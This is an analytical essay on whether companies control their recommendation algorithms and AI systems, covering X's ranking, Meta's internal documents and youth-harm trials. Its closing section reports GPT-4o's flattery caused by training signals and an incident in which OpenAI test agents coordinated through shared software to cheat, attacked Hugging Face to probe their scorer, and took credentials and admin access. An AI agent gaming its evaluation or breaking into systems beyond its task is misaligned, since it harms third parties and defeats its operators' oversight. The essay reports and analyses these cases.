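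This research used a control group from 2016, but its measurements date from 2020, so it can't show whether Twitter's ranking leaned right from the start. Gauthier and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a study of how feeds changed when Twitter introduced the algorithm in 2016.

### A multiplier for one account

In February 2023, less than four months after the sale, Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet received nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, Musk flew back to California that night to demand an explanation, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

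By Monday afternoon, Twitter's engineers had changed the code to multiply the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and to exempt him from the filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. After users complained that they could see little else, the company reduced the multiplier but did not remove it.

Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023) quotes his claim that his likes and views over six months disproved the story, though he admitted to a brief bug. But he had also joked about his tweets being force-fed to users and asked people to wait while the company adjusted the "algorithm".

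If Platformer is right, staff could give the owner what he wanted within a day. Narayanan warned that doubling or quadrupling a post's score has unpredictable effects, but the effect of multiplying it by 1,000 is much easier to predict, because it puts the account above everyone else. Platformer also describes a loss of control, since the engineers did not know before the change why Musk's reach was low. Many people had blocked or muted him, but some internal estimates also suggested that his tweets appeared only about half as often as they should have. An engineer who offered a simpler explanation, that public interest in Musk had declined, had already lost his job.

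Filling feeds with Musk's tweets annoyed users, so it is hard to see what the company gained. The change was not necessarily a political intervention either, since Musk apparently wanted more attention for himself, even when he tweeted about football.

### Who gained reach that month

Milli and colleagues surveyed people to compare how they felt about ranked and chronological tweets. They happened to collect their data between 11 and 27 February 2023, a period mostly after the reported change. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the data to see which accounts gained from the ranking. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so they matched all 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

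Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and the ranked feeds of 179. Biden's presidential account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones. The right-wing commentator Jack Posobiec appeared in 32 more ranked feeds than chronological ones, while the Associated Press appeared in 40 fewer and the New York Times in 33 fewer. Musk's gain fits Platformer's report but doesn't confirm it, because his posts might have ranked highly without help.

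Right-leaning accounts as a group gained from the ranking in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Efstratiou and his colleagues compared 2,667 accounts to test several explanations together. Accounts did better if more of their tweets stirred up conflict, and better still if Musk had replied to them or reposted them since buying the company. After adjusting for these and other differences, the researchers found that right-leaning accounts gained no more than neutral ones.

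These adjustments do not rule out the owner's influence. Musk interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict, and with 28 left-leaning ones, about half as many. If his attention raised their reach, adjusting for it removes from the estimate one way he could have tilted the feed. A company could produce a political tilt without a political rule in its code if it boosted its owner's account and he replied mostly to people on the right. Left-leaning accounts also still lost reach compared with neutral ones after all the adjustments, so part of the gap between left and right remains unexplained.

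Causation may also run the other way, with Musk replying to certain accounts because the ranked feed was already showing them to him. The same data support the structural account, since about 30% of the average right-leaning account's tweets stirred up conflict, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. A language model classified the tweets, and the researchers checked its classifications against only 200 tweets labelled by one person.

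### The jump in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) collected public engagement figures from January to October and found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after that date, compared with 57% for other prominent political accounts. Retweets of his posts rose by 238%, compared with 152% for the other accounts.

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes how the researchers got these results. To find the date of the change, they used CUSUM, which subtracts the average from each figure and keeps a running total. The total falls while views are below average and climbs once they are above it, so the turning point marks the change. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the rise in Musk's views with the rise for the other accounts. If Musk's views had risen by the same 57% as the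 others', they would have reached 1.57 times their old level. They reached 2.38 times that level, about 52% more than predicted.

The comparison assumes that, without a change to the algorithm, Musk's view counts would have grown at the same rate as everyone else's. That is hard to believe, because he had just become one of the main figures in the campaign. A gunman had also tried to kill Trump that day. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions the attempt and had not been peer-reviewed.

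Graham and Andrejevic also compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones. The Republican accounts gained more views after the endorsement, but retweets did not differ significantly between the two groups. X may have been showing the Republican posts to people who cared less about them, or ten accounts may be too few to detect a difference. The groups were also poorly matched, since the Democrats were politicians and the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

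For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara instead ran 120 test accounts with left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced or neutral profiles, and collected more than nine million tweets from October to November 2024. Across all the profiles, X concentrated exposure on a few very popular users. Right-leaning authors benefited most when X recommended posts by people the test accounts did not follow. The audit began after both the sale and the July jump, so it can't show whether either caused the tilt.

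### What the published code leaves out

Pixel Envy wrote in November 2024 that X had published no updates to its public code since July 2023. Outsiders therefore could not use that code to check whether X had introduced a boost in July 2024.

The original release of Twitter's code in March 2023 contained labels for tweets by Democrats, Republicans and Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think the labels were probably there for testing, although they look incriminating. A company can label tweets to measure a bias as well as to create one.

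Code can also mislead readers when it seems clear. Efstratiou and colleagues found that paying subscribers' accounts gained no more reach than unverified ones in the month before the 2023 release, although the released code included a multiplier for subscribers that would lead someone reading only the code to expect a large advantage. The multiplier may not yet have been in force, or it may mostly have shown the same people more posts by subscribers, which a count of distinct viewers would miss.

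### The same feed under two owners

Three of these studies compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, so together they show roughly how the ranking worked before and after the sale.

| | Huszár and colleagues, 2020 | Efstratiou and colleagues, February 2023 | Gauthier and colleagues, summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | The main right-wing party gained more reach in six of seven countries | Right-leaning accounts gained reach and left-leaning ones lost it | Conservative posts rose by about 20%, liberal ones by 3% |
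| Politicians and officials | All parties gained reach | Accounts with a government label lost reach | Posts by official accounts hardly changed |
| News | Links to left-wing and right-wing outlets gained reach | News organisations were among the biggest losers | Posts by news outlets fell by 58% |

The ranking favoured the right more than two years before Musk bought the company, so his politics cannot be the only cause, though they may have increased the tilt. The studies can't show whether his politics had this effect, because they measured different things in different countries, and a party's reach in Canada is not comparable with the share of conservative posts in an American's feed.

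The treatment of news seems to have changed more, though here too the measures differ. Huszár and colleagues counted links that anyone shared, while the later studies looked at the outlets' own accounts. If the change is real, the motive could be commercial, because a company that sells advertising has a reason to keep people on its own site. Accounts that posted many links to other websites did lose reach in February 2023.

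In the summer of 2023, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones. An owner pushing his views on people who don't share them could produce this gap. It could also arise if Democrats often reply to conservative posts in anger, because a model that counts replies would then show them more of those posts.

Another problem with comparing feeds before and after a sale is that users change too. Suppose conservative posts make up 20% of the posts available to a user before the sale and 24% of the ranked feed. Some liberals then leave and some banned conservatives return, so conservative posts now make up 30% of what is available and 36% of the feed. The feed is much more conservative, but the ranking multiplied the conservative share by 1.2 both before and after the sale.

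A decisive audit would therefore hold the supply of posts fixed. The company, or a regulator with access to its systems, could take one saved batch of posts and rank it for the same users with the versions of the algorithm from before and after the sale. To separate the staff's decisions from what the model had learned, it would also need to train both versions on the same records of user behaviour. If the newer version still favoured the right more, the cause would be something the staff had changed. Repeating the 2020 measurements after the sale, with the same control group and the same kinds of account, would be a weaker test but much easier.

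### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube adjusted its recommendations in 2019, without a change of owner, to reduce the spread of borderline content (videos that come close to breaking its rules). Later audits have not found the extreme effects that critics feared. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2024 study of YouTube among those that found little evidence of filter bubbles. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* cites a YouTube study that found only mild political echo chambers and a moderately conservative tilt.

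These findings could mean that the correction worked or that the problem was always smaller than critics thought. They also concern political variety more than borderline videos. To measure the correction's effect, researchers would need the same audit from before and after 2019, and YouTube has since closed the data service that made many such audits possible. The test also requires knowing how much viewing time the company gave up, which outsiders can't determine.

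TikTok's American business changed owners in 2026 under a law that required its sale. If researchers recorded the feed beforehand, the sale could be a cleaner test of an owner's influence than Twitter's sale was. What people see on TikTok depends much less on the accounts they follow, so a chronological feed is a poor baseline. Auditors would instead need test accounts that watch and skip the same kinds of video before and after the sale. If the sale affected only the American feed, identical accounts in Canada could show what would have happened without it.

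Pixel Envy wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated partisan influence by TikTok, despite public fears. A partisan tilt that appeared after the sale, and only in the United States, would therefore be stronger evidence of an owner's influence than anything researchers have found at X. But a tilt may have existed undetected before the sale, and researchers who started recording only afterward could not tell it from a new one.

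## Internal documents and court evidence

An audit can show that a feed favours certain posts, but it can't show whether anyone at the company knew, what changes staff proposed, what the company would have lost by adopting them or who rejected them. Most of the public evidence on these points comes from Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager, left the company that year with copies of thousands of pages of internal research and memos, which The Wall Street Journal used for a series called *The Facebook Files* (2021). Reuters obtained another set of documents in 2025, and lawyers have since shown more to juries.

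### The 2018 formula and its partial fix

Facebook said its 2018 formula would encourage "meaningful social interactions". By 2019, political parties in Europe were telling its researchers that the formula rewarded attacks. According to the Journal, one party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

Staff had a partial fix, which was to remove the advantage that the formula gave to posts predicted to keep being reshared. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health in spring 2020, and staff proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to a memo from that April, Zuckerberg would not go further if the change noticeably reduced "meaningful social interactions", by then the name of a score the company used to judge the feed.

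The memo shows who made the decision and what he wanted to protect. But the score counted comments and reshares, including those in arguments, so part of the loss he wanted to avoid might have been good for users. This looks like Winner's reverse adaptation, in which a company comes to value what it can measure.

Facebook told the Journal that any ranking formula will promote some objectionable posts, and that it employs a team to limit them. In October 2021 Zuckerberg added that accusing the company of pushing angry posts for profit made no sense, because advertisers don't want to appear beside them. These replies answer the charge that Facebook set out to make people angry, but not the narrower charge that Zuckerberg accepted a known harm to avoid losing user activity.

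In a 2022 talk described in *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022), Haugen said that Facebook gives the most reach to the most extreme ideas but "didn't set out to do it", and blamed a series of separate business decisions. For example, when friends' posts weren't enough to keep users on the site, Facebook began to promote groups, and sometimes added people to them automatically. She said that 65% of the people who joined neo-Nazi groups in Germany in 2016 did so because Facebook had suggested them. Some of those people would presumably have found such groups anyway, so the suggestions caused fewer memberships than the figure implies.

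In harsher testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021, she said that Facebook's leaders knew how to make their products safer but put profit first, and that Zuckerberg, who controlled more than 55% of shareholder votes, answered to nobody. The two statements are compatible if the harm was unplanned at first but continued after executives knew about it.

### Instagram's research on teenage girls

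When Instagram's researchers asked teenagers how the app affected them, 32% of girls who felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made them feel worse. A 2019 slide presented this kind of result as if it applied to all teenage girls, stating that Instagram made body image worse for one in three of them. If half of all teenage girls felt bad about their bodies, 32% of that half would be 16% of all teenage girls.

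Facebook pointed out the difference. It also said that the survey covered twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that for all of them except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The answers are also the girls' own judgements about cause and effect, which a survey cannot verify.

The evidence that Facebook knew of a possible harm is stronger than the evidence that it had a remedy. Teenagers had said that like counts made them anxious, so the company tested hiding them, but the test found no improvement in teenagers' overall well-being. Facebook gave users the option to hide them in 2021 anyway. Anton Korinek's *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, published by Brookings, summarises Haugen's complaint that the company did not do enough about what it had learned. That criticism is fair if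 Facebook stopped looking after one remedy failed, but it is less serious than the charge that the company refused a remedy that worked.

### The vaccine campaign

In March 2021 Zuckerberg launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but Facebook became a major source of misinformation about them. The Wall Street Journal concluded that he "couldn't steer the platform as he wanted". Korinek treats the episode as a failure of direct alignment, and most of the other problems in the Facebook Files as failures of social alignment.

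Much of the trouble came from opponents of vaccination, who filled the comments under health organisations' posts in favour of it. Staff estimated that about 41% of comments on English-language posts about vaccines risked discouraging people from getting vaccinated. They also warned that the company's software was bad at detecting such comments in English and could barely detect them in any other language.

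In a Facebook test reported by the Associated Press in October 2021, ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of expected engagement cut the amount of debunked material in people's feeds by about 12%. Facebook adopted some of its researchers' suggested changes in April 2021 and shelved others. One researcher proposed switching off some comments on vaccine posts until detection improved, but got no response at the time. Facebook said that it had made considerable progress, and that vaccine hesitancy among its American users had halved since January.

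Facebook's failure to control comments on vaccine posts is the best case for the loss-of-control account in the Facebook Files, since Zuckerberg had nothing obvious to gain from failure and had publicly committed himself to success. He could not get the result he wanted with the detection software he had while comments stayed open. It is too strong to say he couldn't steer the platform, because Facebook could have closed comments on vaccine posts in a day, though that would also have kept supporters and people with honest questions from commenting.

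### The election measures that Facebook withdrew

Facebook did have effective tools a few months earlier. Bagchi and colleagues found that its emergency changes around the 2020 election reduced misinformation in the feed. The company withdrew many of them after the vote, then reinstated some when a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Haugen accused Facebook of again putting growth ahead of safety.

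Facebook replied that it had adjusted the measures as conditions changed, kept those it needed through February, and made some permanent, such as not recommending political groups. It also denied that withdrawing the others had caused the attack.

The withdrawal shows that someone at Facebook decided how much misinformation to accept, but not why. Measures that demote doubtful posts also demote some accurate ones, and a company might reasonably tolerate that for a few weeks but not for years. A document would support Haugen's explanation over Facebook's only if it recorded how much the measures reduced activity and showed that Facebook withdrew them for that reason.

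### What Meta would pay to stop scams

In late 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described Meta's internal documents on advertising in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion advertisements a day that showed clear signs of fraud. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he would not give a corrected one.

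Meta's software had already flagged many of the advertisers, but the company banned them only if the software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Of every 20 advertisers exactly at that threshold, 19 would be expected to be fraudsters and one to be honest. The threshold is therefore right only if banning one honest business does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in place, and whoever chose it was treating those harms as equal.

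That somewhat overstates Meta's tolerance, because Meta charged suspects below the threshold more in its advertising auctions, so they won fewer of them. People saw fewer scams as a result, while Meta earned more from each one that remained. Stone said that tests of the policy showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue, which suggests that profit was not the policy's main purpose.

According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. In another document, staff compared expected fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements carrying the most legal risk. According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone said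 that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta acts only when forced. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The clearest test was in Meta's Chinese business, which sells advertising to Chinese companies that want customers abroad. In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned advertisements. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, after what a document described as a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", the company asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

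Meta earned $18.4 billion from China in 2024, so a reduction of ten percentage points was worth about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of the company's total revenue. The cost would have been lower if honest advertisers had bought some of the space. Even so, 1.1% is about seven times the limit that applied to the vetting team the following year.

Stone's account of what Zuckerberg said may be right, since Reuters could not establish the details of Zuckerberg's involvement, but it doesn't explain the other decisions. In February 2025 managers chose to permanently tolerate a higher rate of misconduct from Chinese advertisers. That May, a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind a group of accounts that had run $28 million of banned advertisements in a month. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone later said the February decision was part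 of a plan to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

Competition doesn't easily explain Meta's tolerance of scam ads. Consultants hired by Meta found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google demanded thorough identity checks. An internal review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. If Meta's rivals could afford to be stricter, Meta probably could too.

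Some of the harm arose without anyone choosing it. People who clicked on a scam were likely to see more scams, because the software that personalises advertisements treated the click as a sign of interest. This feedback loop, which Lerman describes, made victims of fraud easier to find.

### Inability that a company could have avoided

In 2022 Meta's staff had good reason to say that they could not stop the scams. A document from that year cited a "lack of investment" in automated detection, and the company classed scam advertisements as low severity. It then laid off everyone on a team that handled complaints about the misuse of brands, and told safety staff to limit their use of computing power because it was needed for virtual reality and AI. By 2023 Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly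 rejected 96% of these reports, a share that staff hoped to reduce to 75%. Stone said that the company had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam advertising.

A memo in which staff say they can't fix a problem is poor evidence that a platform is out of control unless it also explains why they can't. At Meta in 2022, the same problem would have looked like a loss of control to an engineer and a cost to an executive deciding the budget, and both would have been right. The crackdown in China suggests that a lack of money and staff was a large part of why the problem hadn't been fixed, since a dedicated team halved it within six months.

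The consultants also judged that Meta could not closely police its Chinese advertisers, because layers of agencies concealed who was buying. But Meta had helped to build that arrangement. It paid the largest agencies a commission of about 10%, let them share accounts with smaller ones, and, when software flagged their advertisements, kept them running until a person could check.

Jarvis notes that Facebook had only two moderators who spoke Burmese around the time that Myanmar's military was using the site to incite violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Hiring more would have taken months, but little money by Facebook's standards. Haugen proposed remedies that don't require reading a post, such as making people open an article before sharing it, or making them copy and paste a post to share it once it has been reshared several times. She said these measures reduced misinformation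 about as well as fact-checkers do, and in any language.

More money would not have solved everything. Software that recognises comments discouraging vaccination must handle jokes, questions and true stories about side effects, and nobody could have bought a reliable version in March 2021. Staff also warned in 2025 that banned advertisers would probably return through other accounts. A critic who calls an inability self-inflicted should be able to say what the company could have bought, roughly what it would have cost, and when someone there knew it was needed.

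### The trials over harm to young users

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, claiming that the companies knowingly tried to addict children, which the companies deny. The first case to reach a jury was in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $6 million against Meta and YouTube, half of it in punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) describes the companies' breach as a failure to warn of the risks of their platforms.

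Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

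Negligence means that a company failed to take reasonable care, so that part of the verdict fits a careless operator as well as a greedy one. The punitive damages are more informative because California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The jury therefore found more than carelessness, but because malice can include knowingly disregarding other people's safety, it did not have to find that anyone wanted children to be harmed. Because the verdict concerned one young woman, it can't establish how much of the rise in teenage distress is due to social media.

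Later plaintiffs in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 Snap had settled the case that would have been its first trial, and that the next trials were due in March. Snap's chief executive had been expected to testify. A settlement is not an admission, and it often keeps the public from hearing testimony that could show who made a decision.

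A New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for young people, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million. He wrote that the "purpose and effect" of Meta's platforms is to optimise engagement, even where this harms teenagers, and compared the harm to factory pollution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Pollution is a textbook externality, and a factory that pollutes is usually working as its owner intended.

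Judge Biedscheid blamed engagement ranking and ordered limits on teenagers' use and on notifications. But he did not think he could lawfully order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta said the state had misrepresented the facts and that it would appeal.

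A group of states sued Meta in federal court in California. At trial, an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which reminds people to stop scrolling, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had publicly promoted the feature. Teenagers may simply not have wanted it, but Meta knew from its own figure that the feature could protect very few of them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal research had found young users running into harmful experiences much more often than the company disclosed.

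Meta settled during the second week of the trial but still denied the allegations. It agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, an annual average of less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, and to limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit. It will also hide like counts on minors' posts, a change that had not improved well-being in its own test. A default limit affects far more teenagers than a reminder they have to turn on, and Meta could have introduced such a limit at any time.

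The settlement also bears on the claim that competition prevents companies from acting alone. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the two-hour limit drops to one hour and Meta pays more, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). C. J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said the plan's success depended on the other platforms following. Meta could want these terms because it fears losing teenagers to its rivals, or because it wants them to share the burden of its defeat in court. But Meta accepted the two-hour limit without waiting for the others, so competition did not make that limit impossible.

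In October, a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over statements about privacy and hate speech. A jury had found 26 of the 29 statements misleading, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). Meta argued that the state had not proved that any consumer was misled, and said it would appeal. The verdict is a reason to be cautious about Meta's replies to other charges, but each reply still has to be judged on its own evidence.

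### How far the documents can be trusted

The table sets out what the company knew in each case and what it did.

| Case | What staff knew | Available fix | Cost of the fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 formula | Parties were posting more attacks | Stop favouring posts likely to be reshared | A lower score for "meaningful social interactions" | Facebook applied it to politics and health only |
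| Instagram and body image | Some girls said the app made them feel worse | Hide like counts, though a test found no benefit | Unknown | Optional from 2021, then required for minors by the 2026 settlement |
| Vaccine campaign | Hostile comments were common and hard to detect | Rank by trustworthiness; close comments | Less discussion, including useful discussion | Facebook made some changes after a delay |
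| 2020 election | False claims were spreading | Emergency ranking changes | Unknown | Facebook used them, then withdrew many |
| Scams worldwide | About 10% of revenue came from banned advertisements | Ban suspects at a lower level of certainty | Lost revenue, with a limit of 0.15% for one team | Gradual cuts, to 5.8% of revenue in 2027 |
| Scams from China | 19% of revenue from China came from banned advertisements | A special team, which cut this to 9% | At most about 1.1% of total revenue | Meta disbanded the team, and the share rose to 16% |
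| Teenagers' time on Instagram | 1.8% of them used "Take a Break" | Time limits that apply by default | Less use by teenagers, amount unknown | Meta agreed to limits in the 2026 settlement |

Staff knew about the problem in every row of the table, but this is weak evidence of how often companies know about the harm they cause. Without a document showing knowledge, a case would probably not have reached a newspaper or a jury. Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to publish, and lawyers chose what would help their clients. Stone complained that the scam documents gave "a selective view", which may well be true. Because outsiders see only selected documents, nobody outside Meta can say what share of its staff's safety proposals it accepts.

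Selective disclosure is less of a problem for claims about a single decision. Even if Meta approved a hundred other proposals to reduce fraud, it still disbanded a team that was succeeding in China. The missing documents could change the explanation, for example by showing that the same staff went on to prevent worse frauds elsewhere. The fall from 19% to 9% and the rise to 16% would still have happened, unless Meta's own measurements were wrong.

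A memo also records what its author thought, which may differ from what the company decided. The employee who refused to punish the Chinese agencies may have had no authority to set policy, and the "revenue guardrails" may have been less strict in practice than a manager's message suggested. Such remarks are stronger evidence when the company's later actions match them. Meta's global targets are consistent with a cautious approach to revenue. The company planned to take three years to cut the share of revenue from banned advertisements from 10.1% to 5.8%, a smaller proportional reduction than its team in China had achieved in six months.

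Meta's settlement with the states could produce evidence with less of this bias. If the court approves it, an independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and can report directly to the attorneys general. The auditor could count both the proposals Meta accepted and those it refused, which neither a whistleblower nor a plaintiff's lawyer has much reason to do.

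## Chatbots and AI agents that acted against their operators' wishes

Meta earned money from the scam advertisements on its platforms. The case for a loss of control is stronger when a system embarrasses its operator, breaks into the operator's computers or forces the operator to delay a product. Several recent examples involve chatbots, and others involve AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running code, searching the web and operating other software.

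### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By that Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

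OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to how the company combined its training signals. These signals rate each answer the model writes during training, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers with high ratings. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

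Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change gives approval 20% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change adds another 20 percentage points, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Staff who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

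OpenAI also tested the finished model, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it judged notifications by their immediate effect on engagement.

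A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to train its chatbot to win approval. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update is good evidence that it did not want this much flattery, but it doesn't show how much the company would accept if users liked it and nobody complained. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. The states claim that ChatGPT feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. If Florida proves its claim, the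 company's interests will explain those harms much better than they explain the April update.

### What xAI chose for Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, is harder to classify because its failures sometimes resembled what its owner had asked for.

| Episode | What people at xAI chose | What xAI apparently did not foresee | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | Someone changed its instructions to require a particular response on a political topic | That the topic would turn up in answers about anything | Reversed the change and began publishing Grok's instructions |
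| July 2025: Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler | Instructions to be blunt and not to worry about offending people | That Grok would echo extremist posts it was answering | Removed the instructions and apologised |
| December 2025 to January 2026: users had Grok make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children | An image editor open to the public, from a company that already offered sexual content | Possibly the scale of the abuse | Limited the tool on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

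xAI called the May change unauthorised and did not name the person responsible. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, so the message may have suited the owner even if nobody in charge approved the change. The result still embarrassed the company, because people who had asked about something else got a lecture on South African politics.

In July, xAI explained that a faulty update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok too responsive to the posts around it. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please, much as OpenAI had said of GPT-4o. xAI had asked for a provocative chatbot, but it failed to predict how far Grok would go, and it had good commercial reasons not to want a chatbot that praised Hitler.

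The images are the weakest case for a loss of control. Anyone who offers the public a photo-editing tool with few limits on sexual content can expect some people to use it on women without their consent. xAI could have imposed stricter limits from the start. Instead, it first kept the tool available on X to paying users, and added the limits only days later, after regulators in several countries had intervened.

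### Meta's written permission

Meta gave its staff and contractors written rules on what its chatbots could acceptably say. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters that these internal rules, which were more than 200 pages long, permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Horwitz asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That is hard to accept because so many departments had approved the document, though a reviewer can miss a few lines in 200 pages. Horwitz also reported, citing two people, that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

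A chatbot that flirted with a child under these rules was doing what Meta, its operator, had permitted. The model may have been as unpredictable as GPT-4o, but its unpredictability did not cause this harm, and Meta could correct the rules by deleting a few sentences.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving one another messages in internal software they shared. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on this improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging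 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Agents joined even when they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Others declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

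Unlike YouTube's clickbait, which increased clicks, the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents had already worked out the answers, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the ones they already had would have been enough.

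OpenAI says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. The agents also harmed their operator directly, causing an outage in OpenAI's research systems on 4 July and gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July.

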